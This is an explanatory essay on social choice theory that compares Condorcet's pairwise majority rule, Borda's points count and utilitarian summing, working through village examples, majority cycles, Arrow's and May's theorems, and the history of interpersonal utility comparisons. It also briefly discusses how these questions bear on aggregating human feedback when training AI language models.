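# Choosing for many people: pairwise majority winners or the sum of utilities

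## Two rules for choosing on behalf of many people

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' separate wishes into one decision. The group might be a country holding an election, a committee hiring one person, or a few friends choosing where to have dinner. When members disagree, someone has to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and two ways of doing this have competed since the late eighteenth century.

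One rule, from the French mathematician and political thinker the Marquis de Condorcet, is to compare the options two at a time by majority vote and choose the one that wins all of its comparisons. The other, the utilitarian rule, is to work out how much each option is worth to each person, add up the amounts, and choose the option with the largest total. The two rules often agree. Most of the argument is about the cases where they don't, and it has led to some famous mathematics, including Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions, and John Harsanyi's case for adding utilities. In the last few years the dispute has also reached the training of AI language models, where developers fit one system to the judgements of many people who disagree.

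### One village, 100 rankings

Suppose a village of 100 people can afford one swimming pool and has three possible sites, A, B and C. A ranking puts the options in order from best to worst, without ties. Three options allow six rankings, all listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, but only two occur in this village. Fifty-one people rank A first, B second and C last. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A last. The profile is the list of everyone's rankings, 100 in this case.

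A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the village, A is the Condorcet winner. The same 51 people prefer A to both B and C, so A wins each contest by 51 to 49, a majority margin of two percentage points. B beats C by 100 to 0 but is not a Condorcet winner because it loses to A. A voting rule is Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner in every profile that has one.

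Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a rule that can fail to choose the pairwise majority winner. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, and an option's Borda score is its total. A gets 2 × 51 = 102 points, B gets 51 + 2 × 49 = 149, and C gets 49, so B wins even though a majority prefers A to B.

Counting votes across the head-to-head contests gives the same totals: A gets 51 + 51, B gets 49 + 100, and C gets 49 + 0. Each option could have won at most 200 votes, so the average share of wins is 51% for A, 74.5% for B and 24.5% for C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, interpret this share as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the option to a randomly drawn rival. On their account, Borda's rule rewards options that are broadly acceptable. In the village,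 49 people put A last and nobody puts B last. They also report the classic complaint that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others can't stand.

*Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) shows that the two rules can disagree with only three voters and four options. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. Option a wins every pairwise contest by 2 to 1 but loses the Borda count to b, 6 points to 7.

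The Borda count gives an option one point less for each step down a villager's ranking. With three options, this assumes that the villager prefers the first to the second exactly as strongly as the second to the last. That may be about right for some villagers and badly wrong for others, but we can't tell which from their rankings.

### The same rankings, two different sums

A utility is a number that measures how good an option is for a person, on a scale where the size of the differences matters as well as the order. If a villager's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, then moving the pool from A to B lowers that villager's utility by 0.1, and moving the pool from A to C lowers it by ten times as much. An option's utility sum is the total of everyone's utilities for it, and the utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum.

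Two different situations could produce the rankings above. In Profile 1, the 51 live close to A and nearly as close to B, while the 49 live near B and cannot reach A. In Profile 2, the 51 can walk to A but hardly anywhere else, while the 49 own cars and don't much mind where the pool goes.

| Site | Profile 1: each of the 51 | Profile 1: each of the 49 | Profile 1: sum | Profile 2: each of the 51 | Profile 2: each of the 49 | Profile 2: sum |
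|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 51 | 1 | 0.8 | 90.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 54.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 44.1 |

Every villager ranks the sites in the same order in both profiles, so a rule that uses only rankings must choose the same site in both. Head-to-head voting chooses A, and Borda chooses B. But B has the largest sum of utilities in Profile 1 and A has the largest in Profile 2, so by the utilitarian standard each rule is right in one profile and wrong in the other. Both mistakes are large. In Profile 1 the majority winner yields 51 when 94.9 was available, and in Profile 2 the Borda winner yields 54.1 when 90.2 was available.

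Borda's rule always finds the largest sum in the special case where the gap in utility between first and last choice is the same for everyone and each person's second choice lies exactly halfway between the two. If everyone's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the three sums are 51, 74.5 and 24.5, which are the shares of wins worked out above.

### When majorities run in a circle

Condorcet's rule has a gap that the village does not show, because some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Three voters are enough:

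- Voter 1 ranks A, B, C.
- Voter 2 ranks B, C, A.
- Voter 3 ranks C, A, B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses one contest by 2 to 1, so whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. Together, the three results form a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

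A Condorcet consistent rule therefore needs a further instruction for such cases, and there are many options. Black's procedure, for example, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count, which here gives a three-way tie at 3 points each. How often cycles occur depends on how preferences are distributed in the population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles would be probable in large electorates if every possible profile were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

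Utility sums never form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order, apart from ties. Suppose voter 1 has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, voter 2 has 0, 1 and 0.5, and voter 3 has 0.2, 0 and 1. The sums are 1.2 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.5 for C, so the utilitarian rule picks B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, but the rule ranks B higher because it counts voter 2's gain of 1 as larger than the other two voters' combined losses of 0.1 and 0.2.

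### Equal say or equal weight

Defenders of the majority winner start from the fact that each villager has one vote in each contest, which counts the same whether the villager is rich or poor, calm or desperate. If the pool goes to B, 51 people can complain that they all wanted A, that they outnumber the rest, and that the village has overruled them because of what it believes about how they feel. The decision would also be unstable, because anyone could call a vote between A and B, and A would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting gives stability against such challenges as a main reason for electing Condorcet winners.

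There is a practical worry too, which is that adding up reported strengths of feeling can reward people for overstating them. The same entry has an example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4 and the highest average wins. One voter reverses the result by raising a favourite from 3 to 4 and lowering the leading rival from 2 to 1. (Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking as well, so this point is weaker than it first looks.)

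Utilitarians add up how much each person gains or loses. In Profile 1, building at A instead of B gives each of the 51 an extra 0.1 and takes 1 from each of the 49, so the total gain is 5.1 and the total loss is 49. Utilitarians think that they too are treating everyone equally, since a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. They don't accept that a slight benefit to one person cancels a heavy loss to another merely because each has one vote. Much of the old fear of a tyranny of the majority is about this situation, in which many people who care a little outvote somewhat fewer people who care a great deal.

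When there are only two options, a person's stake is the difference in utility between the option they prefer and the other one. If all stakes are equal, majority rule also produces the largest utility sum. If they are unequal, the largest sum comes from a weighted vote in which each person's weight is proportional to their stake, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice credits to Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey. In Profile 1, the 51 people who prefer A to B have stakes of 0.1 and the 49 who prefer B have stakes of 1, so B wins the weighted vote by 49 to 5.1. In Profile 2, the stakes are 0.9 and 0.2, so A wins by 45.9 to 9.8. Someone who thinks that stakes are usually about equal can therefore support majority rule on purely utilitarian grounds.

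The difficulty with summing utilities is knowing how much each person has at stake. If we multiply the utilities of the 49 in Profile 2 by five, each of them still ranks the sites as before, and the gap between B and C is still half the gap between B and A. But the sum is now 247 for A and 250.1 for B, so the winner changes. The villagers' own preferences don't determine whether the right multiplier is one or five. Choosing between them requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses, and many economists have doubted that such judgements mean anything. Majority voting doesn't require these judgements. A utilitarian can answer that giving everyone one vote doesn't escape the problem, because it treats everyone's stakes as the same, and the result can be bad if they aren't.

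### When a group needs one choice at all

Much of this conflict disappears if people do not have to share the result. If each villager had a pool at his or her favourite site, the utility sum would be 100 in both profiles, more than any single site can provide, and no majority would have overruled anyone. Building that many pools would cost too much, but the friends could each have the dinner they prefer if they were willing to eat apart. People already decide some matters individually, such as which side to sleep on, and hardly anybody would think of holding a vote on them.

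Whether providing for people separately settles the matter depends on what they care about. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls a preference "private" if it concerns only what the person gets and "nosy" if it concerns what others get. "Nosy" is not a criticism here, since it covers both the wish that nobody should receive instructions for building a bomb and the wish that other people should be treated fairly.

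Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that when people have such preferences, leaving each person free in his own sphere can lead to an outcome that everyone ranks below another. In his example, Prude and Lewd have to settle which of them, if either, reads a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, but both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

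Developers of AI language models can to some extent choose whether to give everyone the same answer or different people different answers. The usual training method fits a single scoring function to the judgements of many people who compare pairs of answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that when those people really want different things, fitting that function already combines their preferences, even if the developers think of it as statistics. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should combine preferences much less. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the average pushes the model towards directness for everybody, when it could give each user the style they prefer.

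That argument is persuasive for style and level of detail, which are mostly private matters. It is less persuasive for nosy preferences, and Gârbacea accepts this by keeping the same safety limits for every user. AI systems that represent different groups may also conflict with each other, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists among the dangers of combining feedback carelessly. So even if each person has a separate assistant, somebody has to decide what none of the assistants may do, and people disagree about that as well.

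## Borda, Condorcet, Bentham and the doubt about comparing utilities, 1781 to 1950

Borda and Condorcet both belonged to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which voted on its new members, and both thought that the usual way of voting could elect the wrong person. On 14 July 1784 Condorcet told the Academy that he would publish a book on majority decisions. A week later Borda read a memoir on elections, whose ideas he claimed to have presented in 1770. No historian has found a trace of that earlier version, according to Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*. Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, added Borda's memoir to the volume for 1781, which was then in press. Brian finds no evidence that the two men ever debated the subject directly.

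### Borda's points

Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, imagined 21 electors who each vote for one of three candidates. A gets 8 votes, B gets 7 and C gets 6, so A wins, even though all 13 supporters of B and C put A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third. He proposed asking every elector to rank all the candidates, because a ballot that names only one leaves out the elector's opinion of the others.

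To turn rankings into a result, Borda gave a candidate merit *a* for a last place, *a* + *b* for a second place and *a* + 2*b* for a first. The equal steps came from an argument about ignorance. The middle candidate might stand anywhere between the other two in an elector's opinion, so "one has no reason to say" that the elector placed him nearer to one than to the other. In modern terms, if every position between top and bottom is equally likely, the average position is halfway. A Borda score is then an estimate of the utility sum by someone who has seen only the rankings. (Borda wrote of a candidate's merit and not of the benefit to the elector, but the arithmetic is the same.)

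He also had to assume that a given place counts the same on every ballot "because of the supposed equality among all the electors". This implies that the distance between first and last choice is as large for one elector as for another, although it sounds like simple fairness. The distances are not equal in the village's Profile 2, where Borda's rule fails to choose the option with the largest sum of utilities.

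In Borda's example, one of A's supporters ranks B second and the other seven rank C second. If first, second and third places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, C gets 47, B gets 42 and A gets 37. C wins on points despite having the fewest first places. C also beats each rival by 13 votes to 8, so Borda's and Condorcet's rules agree here.

Borda also worked out how many first places a candidate needs to be certain of winning on points. With three candidates, a candidate needs more than two thirds of the first places. With as many candidates as electors, a candidate needs all of them, which Borda noted was the rule for electing the king in "a nation of the North" (Poland). A candidate with fewer first places than this can lose, as A does in the village, but Borda did not consider this a defect because he thought the points total showed what the electors wanted.

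### Condorcet's 81 voters

In his *Essai* of 1785, a long book on applying probability to majority decisions, Condorcet described the points method of a "celebrated Geometer", without naming Borda. He praised its simplicity, then gave an example in which it fails. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, sets out the example's 81 ballots as follows.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
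| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But A has 31 first places, 39 second places and 11 last places, while B has 39, 31 and 11. B's score therefore exceeds A's by eight times the difference between the points for first and second place, so B wins under any points system that values a first place more than a second.

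This happens because of where voters rank C. With 2, 1 and 0 points, a ballot separates A and B by one point if they are adjacent and by two if C is between them. Ten voters rank B first, C second and A last, while only one ranks A first, C second and B last. These ballots give B a net nine extra points, which turns A's lead of one vote into a deficit of eight points.

Condorcet's objection to Borda's method, developed in a 1788 book, was that a comparison with C is irrelevant to whether A is better than B. Pierre Daunou, a scholar and politician who reported on the method after Condorcet's death, made the same objection. In a passage quoted by the Mathematical Association of America, he wrote that two candidates' totals vary with the number of their competitors and the places those competitors occupy.

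Borda's defenders can reasonably reply that a voter who ranks C between B and A probably sees a larger difference between B and A than a voter who ranks them next to each other, so C's position says something about strength of preference. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a modern version of this defence. But the inference is only probable, and voters may also move C on purpose. In the village, if the 51 supporters of A pretend to rank B last, the Borda scores become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and A wins. Blin, in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, argues that Condorcet ignored third options precisely to resist such tactics.

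### Votes as evidence

Condorcet's deeper reason for working with pairs was that he saw a vote for A over B as a judgement that A is better than B, which may be mistaken. Barnett explains that a jury decides correctly when it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent, and that Condorcet thought a legislature does so when it chooses the law that best serves the common good. On this view, the purpose of voting is to find the right answer as often as possible.

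The jury theorem, as it is now called, concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If *p* is below one half, that chance falls towards zero. For three voters with *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

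The theorem needs strong assumptions. Condorcet first assumed that voters have equal insight, act in good faith and do not influence each other, and later in the *Essai* he examined what happens when voters do not meet these conditions. For example, if a hundred voters have all read the same misleading newspaper, their majority is much less reliable than the formula suggests.

With three or more options, the pairwise judgements can contradict each other. In Condorcet's example of 60 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A. He wanted the answer most likely to be correct, but his instructions for finding it were obscure. In 1988 the economist Peyton Young reconstructed them as a maximum likelihood problem, which means finding the ranking that, if true, would make the observed votes most probable. Suppose that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability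 *p*, above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. Each pairwise vote then multiplies a proposed ranking's likelihood by *p* if it agrees with the ranking and by 1 − *p* if it disagrees. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, whatever the value of *p*.

In the 60-voter cycle that ranking is B, C, A, which agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 100, and the other four agree with fewer. The method overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the one for A over B. When there is a Condorcet winner, the most likely ranking always puts the winner first.

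Young found that the most likely ranking need not have the most likely best option at the top, so this is not a clear victory for Condorcet over Borda. The 81 ballots show why the two can differ. To find the chance that A is best, we add the likelihoods of both rankings that begin with A. These agree with 170 and 113 of the pairwise votes, and the two that begin with B agree with 169 and 130. If voters are fairly reliable, the ranking with 170 outweighs all the others, and A is more likely to be best. If they do little better than a coin toss, the second ranking in each pair matters almost as much as the first, and B is ahead with a total of 299 against 283. When all rankings are equally likely beforehand, the lead passes from B to A at a *p* of about 51.5%. So even on Condorcet's own view of voting, Borda's rule is the better guide when individual judgements are very poor.

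None of this helps much when people want different things. The 51 villagers who prefer A and the 49 who prefer B are all right about which suits them better, so there is no mistake for the majority to correct. Asking a thousand more villagers would reveal more about who lives where, but it wouldn't bring anyone closer to a hidden right answer. Unlike an outvoted juror who learns that the majority was right, a villager who can't reach the pool has no reason to be glad to have lost the vote. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young separates these two views of disagreement, one calling for a fair compromise between values and the other for the answer most likely to be true. He argues that under suitable conditions both lead to Condorcet's method, but the first route needs a separate argument about fairness that probability can't supply.

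In the *Essai*, Condorcet acknowledged that people first adopted majority rule to keep the peace, "to place the authority where the force was", rather than to find the truth. We can treat the village's decision as a question of fact if every villager votes on which site is best for the whole village, as Condorcet hoped legislators would. But then the voters need to know what makes a site best for the village when the villagers want different things.

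### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's unit

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed adding up the pleasures an act causes each person and subtracting the pains, taking account of how intense and lasting they are, and then adding the results for everyone affected. The best act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham offered this as a standard for judging laws, but it includes no way to find out what anyone feels.

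Bentham doubted that different people's happiness could be added together. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes him as writing that one man's happiness will never be another man's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". He continued to add them because he thought political reasoning would come to a halt otherwise.

Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist, tried to supply the missing unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He proposed measuring pleasure in the smallest increments a person can notice and counting every increment as equal, whoever feels it. A society should then maximise the total over all its members and over time. Edgeworth did not assume that everyone has the same capacity for pleasure, and he accepted that the largest total might require giving more to people who get more pleasure from what they receive.

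Later economists mostly used the sum to argue in the other direction. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of his income, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before. If one person has 64 pounds and another has 1, their utilities are 8 and 1, which sum to 9. If the richer person gives the poorer one 15 pounds, they have 49 and 16, and their utilities are 7 and 4, which sum to 11. Edgeworth and the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou developed this argument for progressive income tax on Bentham's foundations. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts this in a hostile history of the idea.

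### Robbins's objection

Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, objected to comparing one person's utility with another's. We can observe that the rich man prefers 64 to 49 and that the poor man prefers 16 to 1, but no choice either man makes for himself shows whether the rich man loses less utility than the poor man gains. If we multiply the rich man's utility by four, he makes all the same choices, but he now loses 4 from the transfer while the poor man gains only 3, so the sum falls. Robbins concluded in 1932 that economists who called the transfer an improvement were adding their own value judgement to the science.

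In a short 1938 article, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins explained how he had come to this view. He remembered a story in which an official in India described Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he could think of no scientific test that would prove him wrong.

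Robbins does not seem to have called such comparisons meaningless, though people often summarise him that way. Mises Wire, an outlet of the free-market Mises Institute, makes this case from the 1938 article. In politics he was willing to count people as equally capable of satisfaction, and he thought his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod had "very slender" practical implications. His claim was about where the assumption of equality comes from. This is narrower than the claim many economists took from him, and harder to answer, although Harsanyi and Sen later tried.

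### Rankings alone

Other economists were giving up on measuring utility even within one person. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that a consumer's ranking of bundles of goods was enough to explain what he buys, without any number for how much he prefers one bundle to another. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reports that after this change most economists also accepted Robbins's position. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* identifies a group who agreed that comparisons of utility between people were value judgements but still relied on them when recommending policies.

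This severely limited what economic theory could conclude. In the village, an economist who accepts only rankings can say that B is better than C, because everyone prefers B, but cannot say whether A or B is better. In 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor suggested calling a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead. But the winners did not actually have to pay, and how much people can pay depends on how rich they are.

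Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 accepted that somebody has to make the ethical judgement and asked only that it be consistent. Their "social welfare function" ranks every possible state of society from best to worst, according to values that the economist takes from outside economics. It usually respects unanimous preferences, and if it does, it must put B above C in the village. That leaves three possible rankings: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. A utilitarian who believed Profile 1 was correct would choose B, A, C, and one who believed Profile 2 was correct would choose A, B, C. Bergson and Samuelson showed how to reason from any of the three rankings once somebody had chosen it, but they gave no procedure for choosing one from the villagers' ballots.

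## Arrow's impossibility theorem and May's defence of majority rule, 1950 to 1952

Bergson and Samuelson assumed that somebody would supply the values for ranking the possible states of society. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether a procedure could derive that ranking from the rankings of society's members. He listed conditions that a reasonable procedure should meet and proved that, with three or more options, no procedure meets them all.

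### One ranking from many

Arrow studied functions that take a profile of everyone's rankings and return a single collective ranking. Rankings may contain ties, so there are 13 ways to rank three options, and three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A society has to adopt a function before it knows which profile will occur, much as a country adopts an electoral system before it knows how people will vote.

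The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions in the form that most writers now use:

- Unrestricted domain: the function has an answer for every possible profile.
- Collective ranking: the answer is always a consistent ranking. It compares every pair of options, and if A is at least as high as B and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
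- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose every preference becomes the collective preference regardless of what the others want.

Instead of unanimity, Arrow's 1950 list required that an option never suffer from rising in someone's ranking, and that people be able to reverse any collective preference by changing their own. Unanimity follows from these two requirements together with independence. Arrow described his conditions as value judgements that people could question, but each looks mild on its own.

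### Shrinking a group to one person

The usual modern proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever every member of the group prefers A to B, whatever everyone else prefers. By unanimity, the whole society is decisive for every pair. The proof then shrinks this decisive group until it contains only one person.

The proof first shows that a group able to decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Now suppose the members rank A first, B second and C third, while each outsider puts B first and ranks A and C in either order. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it must put A above C. By independence, the collective ranking of A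 and C depends only on how individuals rank those two options. The group is therefore decisive for A over C, meaning that A ranks above C whenever all its members prefer A to C, whatever the outsiders prefer.

A second profile shows that the group is also decisive for C over B. The members rank C, A, B, and each outsider puts A last and ranks B and C in any order above it. C ranks above A by unanimity, and A ranks above B by assumption, so C ranks above B however the outsiders rank B and C. Applying the same two arguments to each new pair shows that the group is decisive for all six ordered pairs of the three options. With more than three options, the same arguments cover every pair.

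The other half of the proof shrinks the group. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into Group 1 and Group 2, and suppose that people have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

These are the rankings of the three-voter majority cycle, with groups in place of single voters. Everyone in Groups 1 and 2 prefers B to C, and together they are decisive, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it follows Group 1's preference against everyone else's, since Group 2 and the outsiders all prefer C to A. By independence, the same thing happens whenever people divide this way over A and C, so Group 1 is decisive for every pair. If A is not above C, then A is below B, because B is above C. Only Group 2 prefers B to A, so in this case Group 2 is decisive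 for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group has all the power of the larger one. We can repeat the argument until the group has one member, who is a dictator. Starting from the whole village of 100, this takes at most 99 steps.

A function cannot avoid all this by declaring a tie whenever people disagree, as Arrow showed at the end of his original proof, which he gave for two people. Suppose one of them ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so A is above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, and A must therefore be above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those two should tie as well.

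### What each rule gives up

Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of a consistent ranking. The result of each contest depends only on how voters rank the two options in it, so the method satisfies independence, but it can produce a majority cycle.

Relaxing the demand for consistency slightly doesn't help much. Suppose we require consistency for collective preferences but not for ties. One function that meets this weaker demand and the other conditions ranks one option above another only if everyone prefers it, and treats every other pair as tied. In the village, it ties A with both B and C, even though it ranks B above C. It also gives every villager a veto. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every function that meets these conditions has a group, possibly a single dictator, whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block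 any collective preference that goes against their own.

Borda's rule always produces a consistent ranking, but it breaks independence. With all three sites on the ballot, B beats A in the village by 149 points to 102. If the council drops C, each ballot gives one point to whichever of A and B it ranks higher, and A beats B by 51 to 49, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's rankings, not the removal of an option, but Borda's rule fails that condition too. If the 49 people who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C, everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but A now has 151 points and B has 149.

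Arrow defended the condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have handed in their lists. He thought that the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and count only the other names. Otherwise, the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. In his example, two voters rank four candidates P, Q, R, S and a third ranks them R, S, P, Q. If first to fourth place earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, P wins with 10 to R's 8. If Q dies and the three remaining places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, P and R tie on 7, although all three voters had ranked Q below P.

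The case of the dead candidate supports Arrow's condition less than it seems to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the voters' preferences stay the same and only the list of available candidates changes, so a rule could recount without the dead candidate and still use information about all the living ones. The political scientist Gerry Mackie raises a more serious objection. Arrow's condition prevents the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election from depending on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, but it also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

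In the 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow argued that we can observe people's preferences only among options that society could choose. That is a reason to ignore voters' opinions of Lincoln, but not their opinions of Nader, which were as observable as their opinions of Gore. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces the condition to logical positivism, the view that a claim about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it. He thinks economists did great harm by bringing this view into welfare economics without much reflection.

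A better argument for independence in elections is that it limits tactics such as A's supporters pretending to rank B last. The political scientist Iain McLean thinks this is reason enough to keep the condition. Lehtinen disagrees in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, arguing that we should judge voting rules by the utility of the outcomes when people vote realistically, and that strategic voting is beneficial by this standard.

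### Why Arrow left out strength of preference

The utility sum doesn't fit Arrow's framework because his functions take only rankings, and the village's two profiles showed that rankings don't determine which option has the largest sum. If we rewrite his conditions for a function that takes comparable utilities, the sum satisfies all of them. It ranks the options consistently for any set of utilities, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks A against B using only people's utilities for A and B.

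Arrow observed that his conditions rule out comparing people's utilities, either by direct measurement or by looking at how they rank other options, as Borda's defenders do with the position of C. He then restated his theorem to say that if we exclude interpersonal comparisons, no satisfactory method works for a wide range of preferences.

Arrow gave only brief reasons for the exclusion. In the 1950 paper he assumed that utility is not measurable "in any sense relevant to welfare economics" and that there is "no meaningful interpersonal comparison of utilities". In his 1951 book he wrote that it seemed to make no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. He went further than Robbins, who had objected mainly to economists presenting such comparisons as science. Arrow asserted this position more than he argued for it, and he built his framework on it.

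Late in life, Arrow became more open to a way of voting that his theorem does not cover, in which voters rate each candidate as very good, good or bad instead of only ranking the candidates. "This changes the nature of voting," he said in a 2012 interview, and he was "a little inclined" to think that scoring candidates in three or four classes was probably the best system.

Grading candidates can avoid the theorem. With an odd number of voters, we can rank candidates by their median grade, the middle one when a candidate's grades are listed in order. This gives a consistent ranking, and the comparison of two candidates depends only on their own grades. But if voters have very different standards for what counts as "good", their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a result close to Arrow's theorem applies. So the voters need some shared understanding of the grades,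 which is a modest kind of comparison between people. Arrow's concession was about how to vote, and he did not say that we can add up utilities.

### May's theorem for two options

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, because a cycle needs at least three. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May gave majority rule a strong defence in this case. He considered rules that take each voter's preference between A and B, or indifference, and return A, B or a tie. He showed that majority rule is the only one that meets three further conditions:

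- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which voter casts which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter swaps A and B, the result swaps too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A, then A wins.

The proof is short. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the village splits 50 to 50, swapping A and B leaves the numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If one villager then switches from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner at 51 to 49, and A still wins if more villagers switch to A. The same reasoning covers voters who are indifferent.

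Other familiar rules each fail at least one of the conditions. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the law favours the existing law, so it breaks neutrality. Giving landowners extra votes breaks anonymity. A rule that always declares a tie isn't responsive.

A utilitarian who knew what each villager had at stake would reject anonymity, because the voting rule that produces the largest sum of utilities counts some people's votes more than others'. May's conditions therefore show that majority rule is the natural rule for someone who has only the votes and no reason to favour any voter or option, but not that it is better than maximising that sum.

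May's theorem also doesn't decide between Condorcet and Borda, because their rules are identical when there are only two options. To extend his result to three options, we could apply his conditions to each pair separately, which would give pairwise majority voting. But comparing A and B separately means ignoring how voters rank C. This is Arrow's independence condition, which Borda's defenders reject. Those who accept it are left with a rule that can produce majority cycles. Borda's rule also treats voters and options equally when there are three options, so appeals to equality can't decide between the two rules.

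### Options along a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a case in which majority cycles can't occur. Suppose we can place the options along a line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Black showed that when an odd number of people have such preferences, called single-peaked, pairwise majority voting produces a consistent ranking. The winner is the median person's favourite, which is the middle one when everyone's favourites are listed in order along the line.

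Suppose five people have to set the entry fee for the pool, and their favourite fees are £1, £2, £3, £6 and £9. The median is £3. Against any lower fee, the people who favour £3, £6 and £9 vote for £3. Against any higher fee, the people who favour £1, £2 and £3 vote for it. So £3 gets at least three of the five votes against any other fee, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

The three-voter cycle can't arise when every voter's preferences are single-peaked. With three options on a line, no such voter ranks the middle one last, but in the cycle every option is some voter's last choice.

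Arrow himself thought that if comparisons of utility are meaningless and the other conditions are reasonable, we must drop the requirement that the function work for every profile. He concluded that collective choice works only if people's values are similar enough. Black's result shows that people's values can be similar in structure even when people disagree about what to do, as the £1 and £9 voters do.

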